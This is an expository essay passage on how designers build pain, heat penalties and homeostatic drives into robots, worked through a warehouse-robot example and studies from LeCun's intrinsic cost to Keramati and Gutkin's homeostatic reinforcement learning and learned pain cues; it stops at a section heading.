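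The warehouse robot might simulate the climb up the ramp in three steps, with the motor at 65, 75 and 85 degrees. At a weight of 2, the heat costs are about 0.33, 1 and 1.67, or 3 in total. In the corridor the motor never passes 60 degrees, so the heat cost is zero. The motor will stay hot for a while after the robot reaches the top of the ramp, beyond the last simulated step, and the critic can add an estimate of that later heat cost. LeCun's formula adds the critic's output at every step. Taken literally, this counts some costs twice, once in the critic's forecast and again when the simulation reaches them. Engineers who combine a planner with a critic commonly add the forecast only at the end of the simulation.

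Planning like this is slow, so LeCun would let the agent train a fast policy to copy the planner's choices. When the agent acts on that policy, it uses neither the world model nor the cost.

Both parts of the cost are weighted sums, so pain in this design raises the total but doesn't rule out any action. Pleasure lowers the total, and can even make a term negative, so enough of it can outweigh a hot motor. A separate module, the configurator, sets the weights to suit the task. If it cut the weight for heat from 2 to 0.2, the trip up the ramp would cost 2.35 instead of 3.25, even with the same thermometer and heat curve. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* includes the violation of "hard-coded behavioral constraints" among the agent's immediate discomforts. But if breaking a constraint only adds discomfort, enough pleasure can outweigh that too.

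### Planners that compare pictures

Since 2022, LeCun's colleagues have developed the world model and the planner much further than the intrinsic cost. The world models belong to a type he proposed, the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A JEPA predicts a compact numerical description of a future camera image instead of the image itself. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a Meta project from LeCun's time there, the robot receives a picture of the finished task. It searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted result comes closest to that picture, carries out the first action and plans again. The quantity it minimises is

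E = ‖predicted description − description of the goal picture‖₁

where the bars with the small 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences. This is recognisably LeCun's planning loop, but the only thing that counts as bad is being far from the goal picture. If a robot put a cup in the right place and burned out a motor on the way, the cost would be zero as long as the picture matched.

Planning with a world model is also far too slow to replace a reflex. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, reports that the robot version of V-JEPA 2 takes about 16 seconds to plan each action. That is about fifteen times as fast as planning by generating video, but still too slow to protect a jammed motor.

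In October 2026 a Meta team that did not include LeCun published a much larger model of the same kind in *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026). The team trained versions with up to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 types of robot. The larger versions planned better on a real arm. Those with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after grasping an object, while smaller ones often opened it by accident. The model takes in the robot's joint states as well as camera images, but the planning cost still compares only images. The basic cost in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026), from November, averages squared differences over 1,280 numbers for each of 256 image patches, and has no separate term for temperature, force or current.

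Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, including LeCun (2026), worked on something closer to a critic in *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models*. They trained a model so that the distance between the descriptions of two states approximates the cost of getting from one to the other, which significantly improved planning on simple control tasks. But the distance predicts how hard a goal is to reach, not how much damage the robot will suffer on the way.

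By December 2025, LeCun had announced that he was leaving Meta and was raising money for a new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs (Smith, 2025). Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* reports that the company raised $1.03 billion in its first round and that its chief executive said it would start with fundamental research. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun said such systems should be controllable and safe "by design", not by fine-tuning. AMI Labs states on its website that world models let a system plan "subject to safety guardrails". This sounds more like a limit than a term in the cost function, but the company doesn't explain there how the guardrails would work. In September 2026, AMI co-founder Michael Rabbat said the company was still researching and building, and gave no product plans or timetable,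 according to Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»* ("Billions chase 'spatial intelligence'").

### What current robots pay for in training

Penalties for heat and strain are much more common in reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on reward. *Olaf* (Müller, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes a walking robot that Disney built in the form of the animated snowman. The robot is 89 centimetres tall, and small motors in its slim neck have to hold up a large head under a costume. These motors often overheated in early tests.

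The team published the reward function with its weights. Most of its more than twenty terms score how smoothly the robot moves and how closely it follows the animators' reference movements. The table lists the terms that protect the body and, for comparison, three of the largest other terms. Where a term has two weights, the first is for standing and the second for walking.

| Term | Effect on reward | Weight |
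|---|---|---|
| Neck joints away from the animated pose | penalty | 40 |
| Staying upright | reward | 20 |
| Leg joints away from the animated pose | penalty | 15 |
| Feet touching each other | penalty | 10 |
| Neck motors warming too fast | penalty | 2 |
| Joints moving too fast towards the end of their range | penalty | 0.5 / 0.2 |
| Hard footsteps | penalty | 0.0025 |
| Torque in the joints | penalty | 0.001 |

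The weights are hard to compare because the terms have different units. Torque is turning force, and the function squares it, so a joint that exerts 10 newton-metres reduces the score by 0.1 points (100 × 0.001) at each time step. The heat in a motor's winding also rises roughly with the square of its torque, so this term roughly penalises wasted power too. The function has no separate term for power use. Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter as an example of training that does account for energy losses in motors.

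The heat term began as a limit. The neck motors had to stay below 80 degrees, a figure the team found by experiment. But a motor heats up far more slowly than a robot loses its balance, so a penalty that began at 80 degrees would arrive long after the movements that caused it. The team therefore turned the limit on temperature into a limit on how fast the temperature T may rise:

rate of warming ≤ 0.312 × (80 − T)

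At 75 degrees, the motor is allowed to warm by up to about 1.6 degrees a second, and at 80 it is not allowed to warm at all. At 85 it must cool by at least about 1.6 degrees a second, which is the fastest it can cool without exerting torque in the team's thermal model. The robot loses 2 points for each degree per second above the permitted rate. Because only this penalty enforces the limit, a robot that could gain more points than it loses by holding its head in the right pose would have a reason to let the motor overheat.

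In practice, the heat penalty was large enough to prevent overheating. When the robot looked up and slowly turned its head from side to side, a policy trained without the heat term brought one neck motor to 100 degrees within 40 seconds, and the team stopped the test. With the heat term, the robot kept up the same motion for an hour, and the motor settled at about 77 degrees. As the motor approached 80 degrees, the robot moved its head towards a more level position. This took more torque at first but less afterwards, so the policy accepted a short-term penalty for a lower one later. The team had frozen the policy by then, but it still received the motors' temperatures as input, so the robot could behave differently when its neck was hot.

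*Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026) uses the same conversion for a four-legged robot, because its motors can't cool much within one practice run either.

Setting the heat penalty too high causes the trouble that the warehouse robot had with a heat weight of 50. Wan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance*, observe that designers often give heat penalties large weights, which make robots move cautiously even when their motors are cool. They trained one network to walk with no heat penalty and then froze it. They trained a second network to add corrections to the first one's commands. The second network's reward fell when it warmed the motors (weight 1,000) or made large corrections (weight 0.1). On a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot that was carrying 3 kilograms,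 the first network alone overheated the motors in about 5 minutes. With the second network added, the robot walked for over 13 minutes.

Wan and colleagues describe their heat penalty as close to zero at low temperatures and rising exponentially from about 50 degrees. But the printed formula penalizes warming at a constant rate up to the safety threshold of 60 degrees, and the rate rises only above that. The formula may contain a misprint, because replacing its minimum with a maximum would make the penalty at 50 degrees about 3% of the penalty at 60, which fits their description.

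Overheating also triggers low-level protection that disrupts walking in robots of this kind, much as derating stalls the warehouse robot on its ramp. The learned penalty helps keep the robot away from that temperature limit.

Neither the Olaf function nor the A1 function penalizes glare, which would make little difference to policies that don't use a camera. They also have no term for battery charge, so a newton-metre of torque receives the same penalty in training whether the battery would be full or almost flat.

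## Drives that depend on the body's needs

A drive is a built-in signal whose strength depends on how far a bodily quantity, such as charge or temperature, is from its set point, the level where it should stay. The same event can therefore count for more or less depending on the state of the robot's body, whereas under a fixed reward or penalty it always counts for the same amount. For example, a fixed reward might give 2 points for every hour of charging, even though an hour on the charger helps a robot with a flat battery a great deal and one with a full battery hardly at all.

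The warehouse robot's heat penalty depends only partly on its body's needs. It varies with the motor's temperature, but cooling the motor by ten degrees reduces the penalty by the same amount whether the motor starts at 75 degrees or 90, and the battery's charge doesn't affect it.

### Essential variables and drive reduction

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby used the term "essential variables" for the quantities that an organism must keep within limits to stay alive. In the late 1940s, he built a machine called the homeostat to show how a mechanism could do this. Each of its four units had a needle that moved in response to electrical signals from the other units. While the needle stayed near the middle of its range, the unit kept its settings. When the needle moved too far from the middle, a rotary switch changed the unit to another of 25 random settings, and kept switching until the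 needle settled.

The homeostat searched for workable settings at random, so nobody had to work them out in advance. But its four units had 25 settings each, which gives 390,625 combinations. *Homeostatic Agent for General Environment* (Yoshida, 2018) attributes the homeostat's failure to scale up to this random search.

Animals search less blindly because they learn what satisfies their needs. The American psychologist Clark Hull proposed an explanation in 1943. In his theory, a need is a deviation from the body's best state, a drive turns the need into behaviour, and an animal comes to repeat whatever reduces the drive. The theory dominated the psychology of motivation for about two decades, but it conflicted with several observations. Animals eat and drink before they have any deficit. People work for money, which reduces no bodily drive. And animals don't find food injected into a vein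 rewarding, even though it reduces their hunger.

### Reward as a shorter distance

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, rebuilt Hull's idea with the mathematics of machine learning. They treat the body's state as a point in a space with one dimension for each regulated quantity. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the current levels and h₁\*, h₂\* the set points, the drive D is a kind of distance between them:

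D = (|h₁\* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂\* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The reward for an event is the amount by which it reduces D:

reward = D before − D after

When n and m are both 2, D is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared deviations. Keramati and Gutkin's paper gives the value as 1, which seems to be a slip. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) gives it as 2.

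Suppose the warehouse robot regulates its charge and temperature, and measures how far each is from its target on a scale from 0 to 1. Charging briefly reduces the charge deviation by 0.3 but warms the robot, which adds 0.1 to the temperature deviation.

- From a battery deficit of 0.6 and heat of 0.2, D falls from 0.63 to 0.42, and the reward is about 0.21.
- From a deficit of 0.3 and the same heat, D falls from 0.36 to 0.30, and the reward is about 0.06.
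- From a deficit of 0.3 and heat of 0.6, D rises from 0.67 to 0.70, so the same charge now earns a small penalty.

These differences arise because the deviations from the set points are squared, which gives large deviations disproportionate weight. If the designer simply added the two deviations, the charge would be worth 0.2 in all three cases, even with the same set points. Taking the square root partly undoes this weighting. If the robot regulated only its battery, the root would cancel the square, and straight-line distance would make every such charge worth 0.3, however low the battery was.

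Keramati and Gutkin therefore choose n larger than m, and both larger than 1. Food is then worth more to a hungrier animal, and a larger portion is worth more than a smaller one, up to the set point. A strong need lowers the value of whatever satisfies a different need, much as calcium deprivation reduces an animal's appetite for phosphorus. The agent also avoids risk, because one large deviation is worse than several small ones with the same total.

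### What the proof covers

Keramati and Gutkin's main result is that an agent which maximises this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points over time, provided that it discounts the future. The reason is easiest to see if time moves in steps. Let D₀ be the drive now, D₁ the drive one step later, and γ the discount factor. Adding up the discounted rewards (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … and collecting the terms gives

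total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, so if γ is below 1, it can raise the total only by lowering the discounted sum of future deviations in the second bracket. If γ is 1, that term vanishes, and over any finite period the total depends only on where the body starts and ends. A robot that let its battery sink to 1% every day and charged it at night would then score as well as one whose battery never fell below half.

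The equation also shows that a drive differs little from the costs in the previous section. If a designer instead gave the robot a cost proportional to D at every step, the best policy would be the same. LeCun's intrinsic cost, which includes low energy reserves, could contain such a term. A robot may still learn more easily from one version than the other. In *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) compared several homeostatic rewards, and the one based on the difference in drive performed best.

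Because the agent looks ahead, it can act before a deficit appears, a behavior Hull's theory couldn't explain. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, animals received a signal and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days their temperature dropped less and less, because they learned to warm themselves when they received the signal. On the ninth day they received the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent with a temperature drive learned the same response. A warehouse robot could likewise learn to charge before the afternoon rush, while its battery is still half full.

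Learning also explains why people work for money, since anything that predicts a fall in the drive becomes valuable. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the injected food gives no reward because animals estimate the reward from taste and smell, before digestion. But then the proof holds only if those estimates are right on average.

Keramati and Gutkin's reviewers at eLife objected that people overeat and take drugs, which is hardly homeostatic. Keramati and Gutkin simulated overeating by adding a fixed reward for very tasty food, regardless of the agent's internal state. The agent then settled above its set point. A warehouse robot also needs rewards for its work, such as points for handling parcels, and these act like the bonus for tasty food. The theorem doesn't cover such a robot, because it applies only when the fall in the robot's drive is its only reward.

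*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes subtracting a homeostatic penalty from the reward, and suggests that this may stop success at a task from making up for severe internal instability. But a large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty, as the urgent parcel outweighed the heat penalty. In the two-variable example, D never exceeds 1.41, so if it is subtracted once per trip, even an ordinary 4-point parcel outweighs a flat battery and the hottest possible motor together.

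### Pleasure with and without need

Lewis and Cañamero (2016), in *Hedonic quality or reward?*, tested what pleasure adds to a robot with drives. They used a Nao, a small humanoid robot, and gave it two variables, "energy" and "hydration", which ran from 0 to 100 with the set point at 100. Each deficit grew by 0.4 every second, and the robot counted as dead when either deficit reached 100. Red balls along the walls of a two-metre-square arena served as food and green balls as drink. Each "bite" reduced the matching deficit by 10. The robot pursued the need with the larger motivation:

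motivation = deficit + deficit × α × cue

The cue is the apparent size of the largest ball of the right colour in view, and α sets how much seeing it adds to the need. Pleasure in this robot is a higher α, which makes a robot that is eating more likely to carry on, even after thirst has become its larger need. This pleasure isn't a reward, because the robot doesn't learn from it.

In one condition, pleasure depended on the robot's needs. The software released a simulated hormone when a deficit suddenly began to fall, and α rose and fell with the hormone level. The excess hormone had a half-life of 3.3 seconds. In three other conditions, α was fixed at 0.1, 0.35 or 0.6. Each condition had ten runs of up to six minutes.

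With plenty of balls in easy view, the robot survived every run. Lewis and Cañamero measured its discomfort on a scale where 0 means no deficit and 100 means death, and the highest fixed α gave the lowest average, 27.1. They then put a box in the middle of the arena, with all the food on one side and all the drink on the other:

| Pleasure (α) | Deaths in ten runs | Mean discomfort |
|---|---|---|
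| Fixed at 0.1 | 9 | 65.7 |
| Fixed at 0.35 | 2 | 52.8 |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 4 | 50.6 |
| Tied to need | 5 | 61.9 |

With too little pleasure, the robot left each ball before it had eaten or drunk enough for the journey. With the most pleasure, it had the lowest discomfort but died more often than with pleasure at 0.35. It spent time reducing the smaller deficit, which lowered the average but let the larger deficit grow towards 100.

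Tying pleasure to need therefore didn't help the robot survive here, though Lewis and Cañamero note that they hadn't tuned the hormone for performance. They found that it did change the robot's behaviour in a way no fixed value could. The robot kept eating about as persistently as it did at a fixed value of 0.35, but went after balls it didn't yet need about as rarely as it did at 0.1.

In the last experiment there were six food balls and only two drink balls. Every robot released a pleasure hormone tied to need, and some also got an extra dose whenever they ate or whenever they drank, regardless of need. Four of the ten robots without the extra dose died, compared with one of the ten that got it for drinking and three of the ten that got it for eating. Average discomfort was 57.6 without the extra dose, 50.1 with it for drinking and 52.2 with it for eating. Lewis and Cañamero conclude that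 even pleasure unrelated to need can help a robot manage its needs. The discomfort figures support this conclusion, but with only ten runs per group, the difference between four deaths and one could easily be luck.

In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, a reward bonus that didn't depend on the agent's needs made the agent overshoot its set point. Such a bonus helped the robot in the arena, probably because the robot had been leaving the balls too early. Whether the bonus does harm therefore depends on what the robot was already doing wrong.

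The Nao's energy and hydration were numbers in its software. Between runs, people recharged its real battery and let its joints cool for at least ten minutes. *A Bio-Inspired Dopamine Model for Robots with Autonomous Decision-Making* described a social robot called Mini in 2024. Mini's deficits also seem to be numbers in software, since they include hunger and thirst, and a robot has no use for water. Mini raised its "well-being" from 50 to about 90 out of 100 and kept it near there for 300 time steps. It couldn't reach 100 because it could reduce only one deficit at a time.

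### A robot that never senses its own heat

A fixed penalty has recently done very well on motor temperature, which really does stop robots. The Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, shuts down when any of its motors reaches about 86 degrees. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) wanted it to walk until its battery was empty. As with Olaf's neck motors, heat builds up too slowly for the robot to learn much about it in a short practice run. The researchers calculated that an extra 10 watts of heat warms a motor by only half a degree in 20 seconds but raises its eventual steady temperature by about 20 degrees.

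They therefore penalised the settling temperature, which a thermal model of the robot predicts from about a second of torques and joint speeds. The penalty begins at 40 degrees and falls mostly on the hottest joints. A robot carrying 5 kilograms at a metre per second without this penalty shut down after 19 minutes and 1.1 kilometres. With the penalty, the robot walked 10 kilometres in 174 minutes before the battery ran out, and its hottest motor stayed 14 degrees below the limit. The room was also warmer during the longer run, at 26 degrees rather than 22.

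This policy never receives the motors' temperatures, so it can't change how the robot walks when they overheat. The penalty, unlike a drive, doesn't depend on how hot the motors currently are. Ségas and colleagues also describe a rival policy by Qian and colleagues that senses temperature. It kept an A1 robot walking with a 3-kilogram load for 27 minutes instead of 7, but it was needlessly cautious when the motors were cool, the same problem Wan and colleagues had observed.

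The robots and loads differ, so these figures don't show which method is better. They do suggest that a drive is unnecessary when one way of walking works well at every temperature, because the robot then gains little from knowing how hot it is. A drive is more useful when the best action depends on the body's current state, as when the warehouse robot has to choose between handling another parcel and recharging.

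### Man and Damasio's argument

In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio went much further, arguing that homeostasis could give robots goals and values, as Science News reported in *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*. Because people maintain today's robots, they said, the robots have nothing to look after and no use for feelings, which alert an animal that something needs attention. They proposed building robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that a cut in the skin would endanger the robot and the robot could detect it. Such a robot would have to keep itself in working order, and would find ways to do so that nobody had programmed. In the end, "Basic goals and values would be organically discovered, rather than being extrinsically designed."

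Man and Damasio also expect such a robot to have something equivalent to feelings. Their claim about goals can stand or fall without that.

Man and Damasio are right that people do most of robots' upkeep, as the Nao's breaks between runs show. But a robot that does its own upkeep doesn't necessarily discover anything. Many robot vacuum cleaners drive back to their docks when the battery is low because a programmer wrote a rule for that. Man and Damasio would presumably answer that their robot has to learn, so a learning robot with Keramati and Gutkin's reward would be a better test.

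Such a robot might learn that the charger is free before the lunch break, or that a heavy parcel on a hot day isn't worth taking up the ramp. Nobody designed the goals it forms this way, but they are instrumental, meaning the robot pursues them only because they help it reach something else. The robot doesn't learn its set points or the shape of D, which Keramati and Gutkin treat as free parameters and leave to evolution. So "organically discovered" is a fair description of the robot's means, but not of its basic goals, which were there before it started learning.

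A designer might try to derive the set points from a more basic goal, such as survival, but would then be supplying that goal instead. Yoshida, for example, redefines the homeostat's objective as the probability of surviving many steps, which would make a full battery good because an empty one ends the run.

### Who chose the set point

An engineer's choice of the set point seems a poor reason to deny that the goal is the robot's own, because ruling out goals with an outside origin would rule out most human goals too. People don't choose to have a body temperature of about 37 degrees or to find thirst unpleasant, yet we still consider a thirsty person's wish for water their own.

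A more promising test is whether anything about the body makes the set point right or wrong. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) asserts that homeostatic parameters are "not arbitrarily defined" because an agent's viability depends on them. This is plausible for a motor, whose insulation fails at a certain temperature whatever set point an engineer chooses. It is much less plausible for the simulated agents in *[Social] Allostasis* (2025), which have default set points of 0.7 for energy and 0.8 for "socialness", and which restore their socialness by approaching and touching one another. Signals modelled on the hormones cortisol and oxytocin can shift these set points, but a lack of company endangers the agents only because their designers wrote a rule that makes it dangerous.

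Even for the motor, the robot acts on the number the engineer entered. If the engineer types 150 degrees by mistake, the robot will keep its motor near 150 until the motor burns out. Animals with badly wrong set points left few descendants, so animals' set points came to match their bodies' needs. Selection can work on robots too. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* describes a homing experiment in which small robots had a battery that lasted 50 cycles and had to return to a nest at least twice to keep moving for all 150 cycles. Evolution, rather than an engineer, shaped how they responded to a low battery. But the battery was simulated, and the experimenters had decided what would count as success.

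A set point chosen by an engineer can therefore give a robot a goal that is its own in roughly the way thirst is ours, even though the robot didn't discover the goal. This requires the robot to do more with the set point than a thermostat does.

### Whether the robot has to be breakable

Vulnerability without a signal gives a robot no goal. Čapek's typist Sulla could end up in pieces in the dissecting room, and she did not object. A signal can produce goal-directed behaviour even without vulnerability, as when the Nao crossed the arena for green balls although no lack of "hydration" could harm it. A learning algorithm receives the same numbers whether or not there is a body behind them. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) calls each of its agents "a vulnerable homeostat", but these agents exist only in simulation.

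A defender of Man and Damasio could say that a real body gives the numbers more physical consequences, which nobody has to script. When a motor overheats, for example, its resistance rises, the battery drains faster and the robot may stall. In *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, Horibe and Yoshida (2024) suggest homeostasis as a possible open-ended objective for autonomous agents, and a body that can fail in many ways would give such an agent more to learn. This is a good reason to work with physical robots, but it doesn't show that they need soft skin, since a Go2 made of metal and plastic can overheat in 19 minutes. A detailed simulator could also reproduce many of the same failures.

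Real damage also makes learning harder, because a robot can't learn from an accident that destroys it. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that started 30 units from its set point and didn't know which states were dangerous. In a million steps, it never went more than 40 units from the set point. It usually stepped back before going far, and each small step in the wrong direction taught it not to repeat that step.

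But that agent could move only one unit at a time. When a wheel jams, the current through the warehouse robot's motor can jump from 12 amps to 48 at once, so the robot has no smaller increases to learn from. The designer has to build in a response to high current before the robot's first run. The more easily a robot breaks, the more of these signals the designer has to supply in advance.

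## How experience changes what a built-in signal does

A designer can decide in advance what triggers a robot's pain signal, but the signal's effect on the robot's behaviour also depends on its later experience. With repetition, the signal can weaken or grow stronger. A cue that had no effect at first, such as a warning light, can come to trigger it. The value system, the mechanism that marks inputs as important and evaluates possible actions, can also change. The memory of a pain can influence choices long after the pain has stopped.

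### Turing's pleasure-pain machine

In a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, Alan Turing described a machine that learns from pain and pleasure. The machine follows a table of what to do in each situation, but most of the table starts out blank. When it reaches a blank entry, it picks an action at random, writes it in tentatively and carries it out. A teacher can send a "pain" signal, which cancels all the tentative entries, or a "pleasure" signal, which makes them all permanent.

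Suppose the warehouse robot works this way and has three tentative entries: take the ramp, slow down at corners, and wait beside the lift. If its motor overheats on the ramp, the pain cancels all three, although only the first led to the overheating. The next time the robot chooses between the ramp and the corridor, it has an even chance of picking the ramp again, because the pain erased the choice without recording that it was a bad one. If someone instead praises the robot while "take the ramp" is still tentative, the pleasure makes that entry permanent, and no later pain can remove it.

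Turing used pain and reward signals to train a machine, on paper, to act as a general-purpose computer. He found the method a little disappointing because it wasn't much like teaching a child. It began with a long period of continuous pain, during which he identified the machine's internal situations from its behaviour.

Most later designs store a number for each action instead of a tentative or permanent entry. Pain can lower this number and pleasure can raise it, without either erasing the action or making it permanent.

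### Getting used to things

Around 2000, researchers at Michigan State University built SAIL, a human-sized robot with two movable camera eyes and 28 touch sensors. It belongs to developmental robotics, which tries to build robots that learn skills gradually, as children do. In *Novelty and Reinforcement Learning in the Value System of Developmental Robots*, Huang and Weng call the part of SAIL's value system that the programmer supplies "innate". This part determines which sensors count as good or bad, so that a pain sensor has a negative value and a sweet taste a positive one, and how those values change over time. They give the example of a newborn who feels a continuous pain less strongly after a while.

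The change they actually built and tested was a loss of interest in familiar sights. This is a form of habituation, the weakening of a response when a stimulus keeps recurring. SAIL predicts what it will see after each action and compares the prediction with what it does see. The novelty n is

n = √(average of (predicted − actual)² / σ²)

where the average runs over all the sensory inputs and σ is the usual size of the error for each input. If every input misses its prediction by three times the usual error, n is 3. If the prediction is perfect, n is 0. The robot then combines novelty with what its teacher does:

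combined reward = α × punishment + β × reward + (1 − α − β) × novelty

Pressing a "bad" button gives a punishment of −1, and pressing a "good" button gives a reward of 1. Huang and Weng gave punishment the largest weight and novelty the smallest, because punishment typically changes an animal's behaviour faster than other reinforcement does.

Suppose punishment has a weight of 0.5 and novelty a weight of 0.2. A punished look at something with a novelty of 3 then earns −0.5 + 0.6, or 0.1, so the robot has a small incentive to look again. Once it can predict the sight perfectly, the same look earns −0.5. The punishment hasn't changed, but it now deters the robot because novelty no longer outweighs it.

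In simulation, the robot could keep looking in the same direction or turn its head 30 degrees left or right. Huang and Weng initially biased it toward staying still. Without a teacher, all three actions had lost their novelty after about 300 steps, and the robot chose among them at random. A changing picture of a toy kept the novelty high, so the robot mostly stared at it. When a teacher then punished staring and rewarded turning right, the robot turned right almost every time.

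The physical robot behaved similarly. At one head position, a moving toy made staying still the most valuable action for the first 200 steps. The teacher began to punish staying still at step 205, and its value became negative. Turning left, which earned the most reward, ended up with the highest value. The software also reduced the learning rate from 0.9 to about 0.3 whenever the teacher gave rewards. A lower rate gives each new experience less weight, so the robot remembered rewards for much longer than novelty.

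These experiments were about where a robot looks, and the punishment was a button press, so they don't show that a pain signal should fade in the same way. A motor at 95 degrees damages its insulation as much in the tenth minute as in the first. If the signal faded, the robot would lose its protection while the damage continued. Fading would make more sense for the signal from a pressure pad under a tight but harmless strap.

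Feng and Zeng's pain model, which treats any mismatch between predicted and actual sensations as injury, could run into this problem by accident. Before the robot starts its task, the model's network learns to predict the robot's sensations. If the network kept learning while the robot was injured, it would learn to predict the sensations of the injured body, the mismatch would shrink, and the pain signal would stop even though the damage remained.

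A signal can also grow stronger as the body wears. In *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, a September 2026 preprint that reports simulations, Maass multiplies the load of each activity by a factor that rises with wear, so the same work produces a stronger signal in a worn joint than in a fresh one. The agent has to keep its total signal below a fixed limit, so it must do less as the joint wears, even though it never calculates how much of the joint is left.

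### Cues that come before the pain

A robot that can recognise what usually comes before an injury may be able to avoid the injury. In Feng and Zeng's model, the cue was a black object. To avoid breaking their Nao robot, the researchers staged the injuries in two ways. In one, they treated the robot's left arm as if it had no elbow, so a bent elbow counted as something like a fracture. When the black object bent the arm, the robot's hand was no longer where the network predicted, the pain signal fired, and the robot called out "OUCH!" In the other, the object hit the arm and the software stopped the arm from moving, to imitate a failed motor.

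An artificial cue neuron fires at the sight of the object, and its connection to the artificial pain neuron changes with the order and timing of their firing. If the cue neuron fires t milliseconds before the pain neuron, the connection grows by 0.5 × e^(−t/10). If it fires t milliseconds after, the connection shrinks by 0.1 × e^(−t/10). With a gap of 5 milliseconds, the connection gains about 0.30 when the cue neuron fires first and loses about 0.06 when the pain neuron fires first, so five pairings with the pain neuron first undo one with the cue neuron first.

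After this learning, the robot moved away from the object before anything touched it. Feng and Zeng programmed the movement itself and note that an animal would have to learn it by trial and error.

The rule creates a problem that they don't discuss. Once the sight of the object triggers the pain signal by itself, the cue neuron fires just before the pain neuron every time, whether or not an injury follows. If learning stays on, even harmless encounters will strengthen the connection. The robot would need another rule to weaken the connection when the expected injury doesn't occur.

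To learn from pain, a robot must also work out which part of a scene predicted the pain. Junge, Qiu and Hughes, in *Bio-inspired Reflex System for Learning Visual Information for Resilient Robotic Manipulation*, gave their robot this problem using a mock stove with round hotplates and indicator lights, where a red light meant that a plate was on. The robot had to clear blocks off the surface without picking up hot ones. The blocks contained battery-powered heaters, so the researchers could rearrange the stove quickly. They defined "hot" as anything above 30 °C, so the gripper was never in serious danger.

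When a temperature sensor on one finger of the gripper detects a hot block, an analogue circuit bypasses the robot's controller and briefly applies 30 volts to the gripper's 12-volt motor. This opens the gripper about twice as fast as the controller normally does. The robot also uses the detection to label the block as hot in its camera image, then uses that image to train a neural network that estimates the probability that a block is hot.

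Picking up a cold block earns 1 point and picking up a hot one costs 2, so the expected reward for picking up a block is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−2) = 1 − 3p

This is positive when p is below one third. The robot therefore picks up a block with a 20% chance of being hot and leaves alone one with a 50% chance. At first the network gives every block a zero probability of being hot, and the robot has to touch hot blocks to learn anything.

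Over 30 arrangements of the stove, the network's confidence about blocks that were hot rose from under 50% to over 90%. It classified every block correctly in 14 of the last 15 arrangements. The blocks were practically identical, so the network must have been using their surroundings. To find out what it had learned, Junge and colleagues pasted a picture of a block at 225 positions on an image of the stove and ran the network on each one, which produced a map of where it predicted heat. In three new scenes containing unfamiliar objects, the map marked the hotplate that was on and left out the one that was off.

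The signal from the finger sensor stayed the same throughout, but the robot learned to predict it from a distance. Junge and colleagues caution that the network was sensitive to how they labelled its small training set and that the amount of exploration needed careful tuning.

### A value system that learns

In Feng and Zeng's robot, a learned cue triggers a pain signal and a movement. A learned cue can have a wider effect if it also controls what the robot learns next. Friston, Tononi and colleagues (1994), in *Value-dependent selection in the brain*, point to systems in the brain that respond to events that mattered in evolution and broadcast that response to many other areas. The broadcast affects which connections change, and so makes useful behaviour more likely. Friston and colleagues call the built-in part of this "innate value". A simple version of such a rule would be:

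change in a connection = learning rate × sender's activity × receiver's activity × value signal

When the value signal is zero, the connection between two cells doesn't change, even if they are active together. At first, only events that the designer chose, such as a hot motor, produce a value signal. But the designer can let the same rule change the connections that lead into the value system. If the sight of the ramp regularly comes just before the motor overheats, that sight gains a connection to the value system and begins to produce a value signal even when the motor is cool. The robot can then use that signal to learn about something that comes earlier still, such as the loading dock's beep for a heavy parcel. Psychologists call this second-order conditioning, because the beep has never come directly before the heat.

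Sporns, Almassy and Edelman studied a value system of this kind in a robot in *Plasticity in Value Systems and Its Role in Adaptive Behavior* (2000). According to Huang and Weng, the study showed that the robot's value system could modulate its own responses in a variety of conditioning tasks. Experience therefore changed both the robot's habits and the system that determined what it learned from.

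SAIL's learning rule can produce a similar effect without changing its innate values. After each action, the robot updates the action's value Q:

new Q = (1 − learning rate) × old Q + learning rate × (reward + γ × best Q in the next situation)

The last term is a learned forecast, discounted by γ. If the next situation has a high value, the action that led to it gains value too, even if nobody pressed the "good" button. When the forecast is wrong in SAIL, the reward that arrives later corrects the value, as long as the robot keeps trying the action. But a value system that uses its own learned responses as evidence of value needs some other check on wrong forecasts.

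Because a learned value signal reaches further, its mistakes can do more harm. Suppose a failing fan lets the motor overheat on several mornings when the same person happens to load the robot. A robot that only learns cues might back away from that person. A robot whose value system learns could also avoid the doorway the person uses and the sound of their trolley, although neither has come directly before the heat. These mistakes would arise even though the designer's rule about temperature was still correct and unchanged.

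### Memory in a body that wears out

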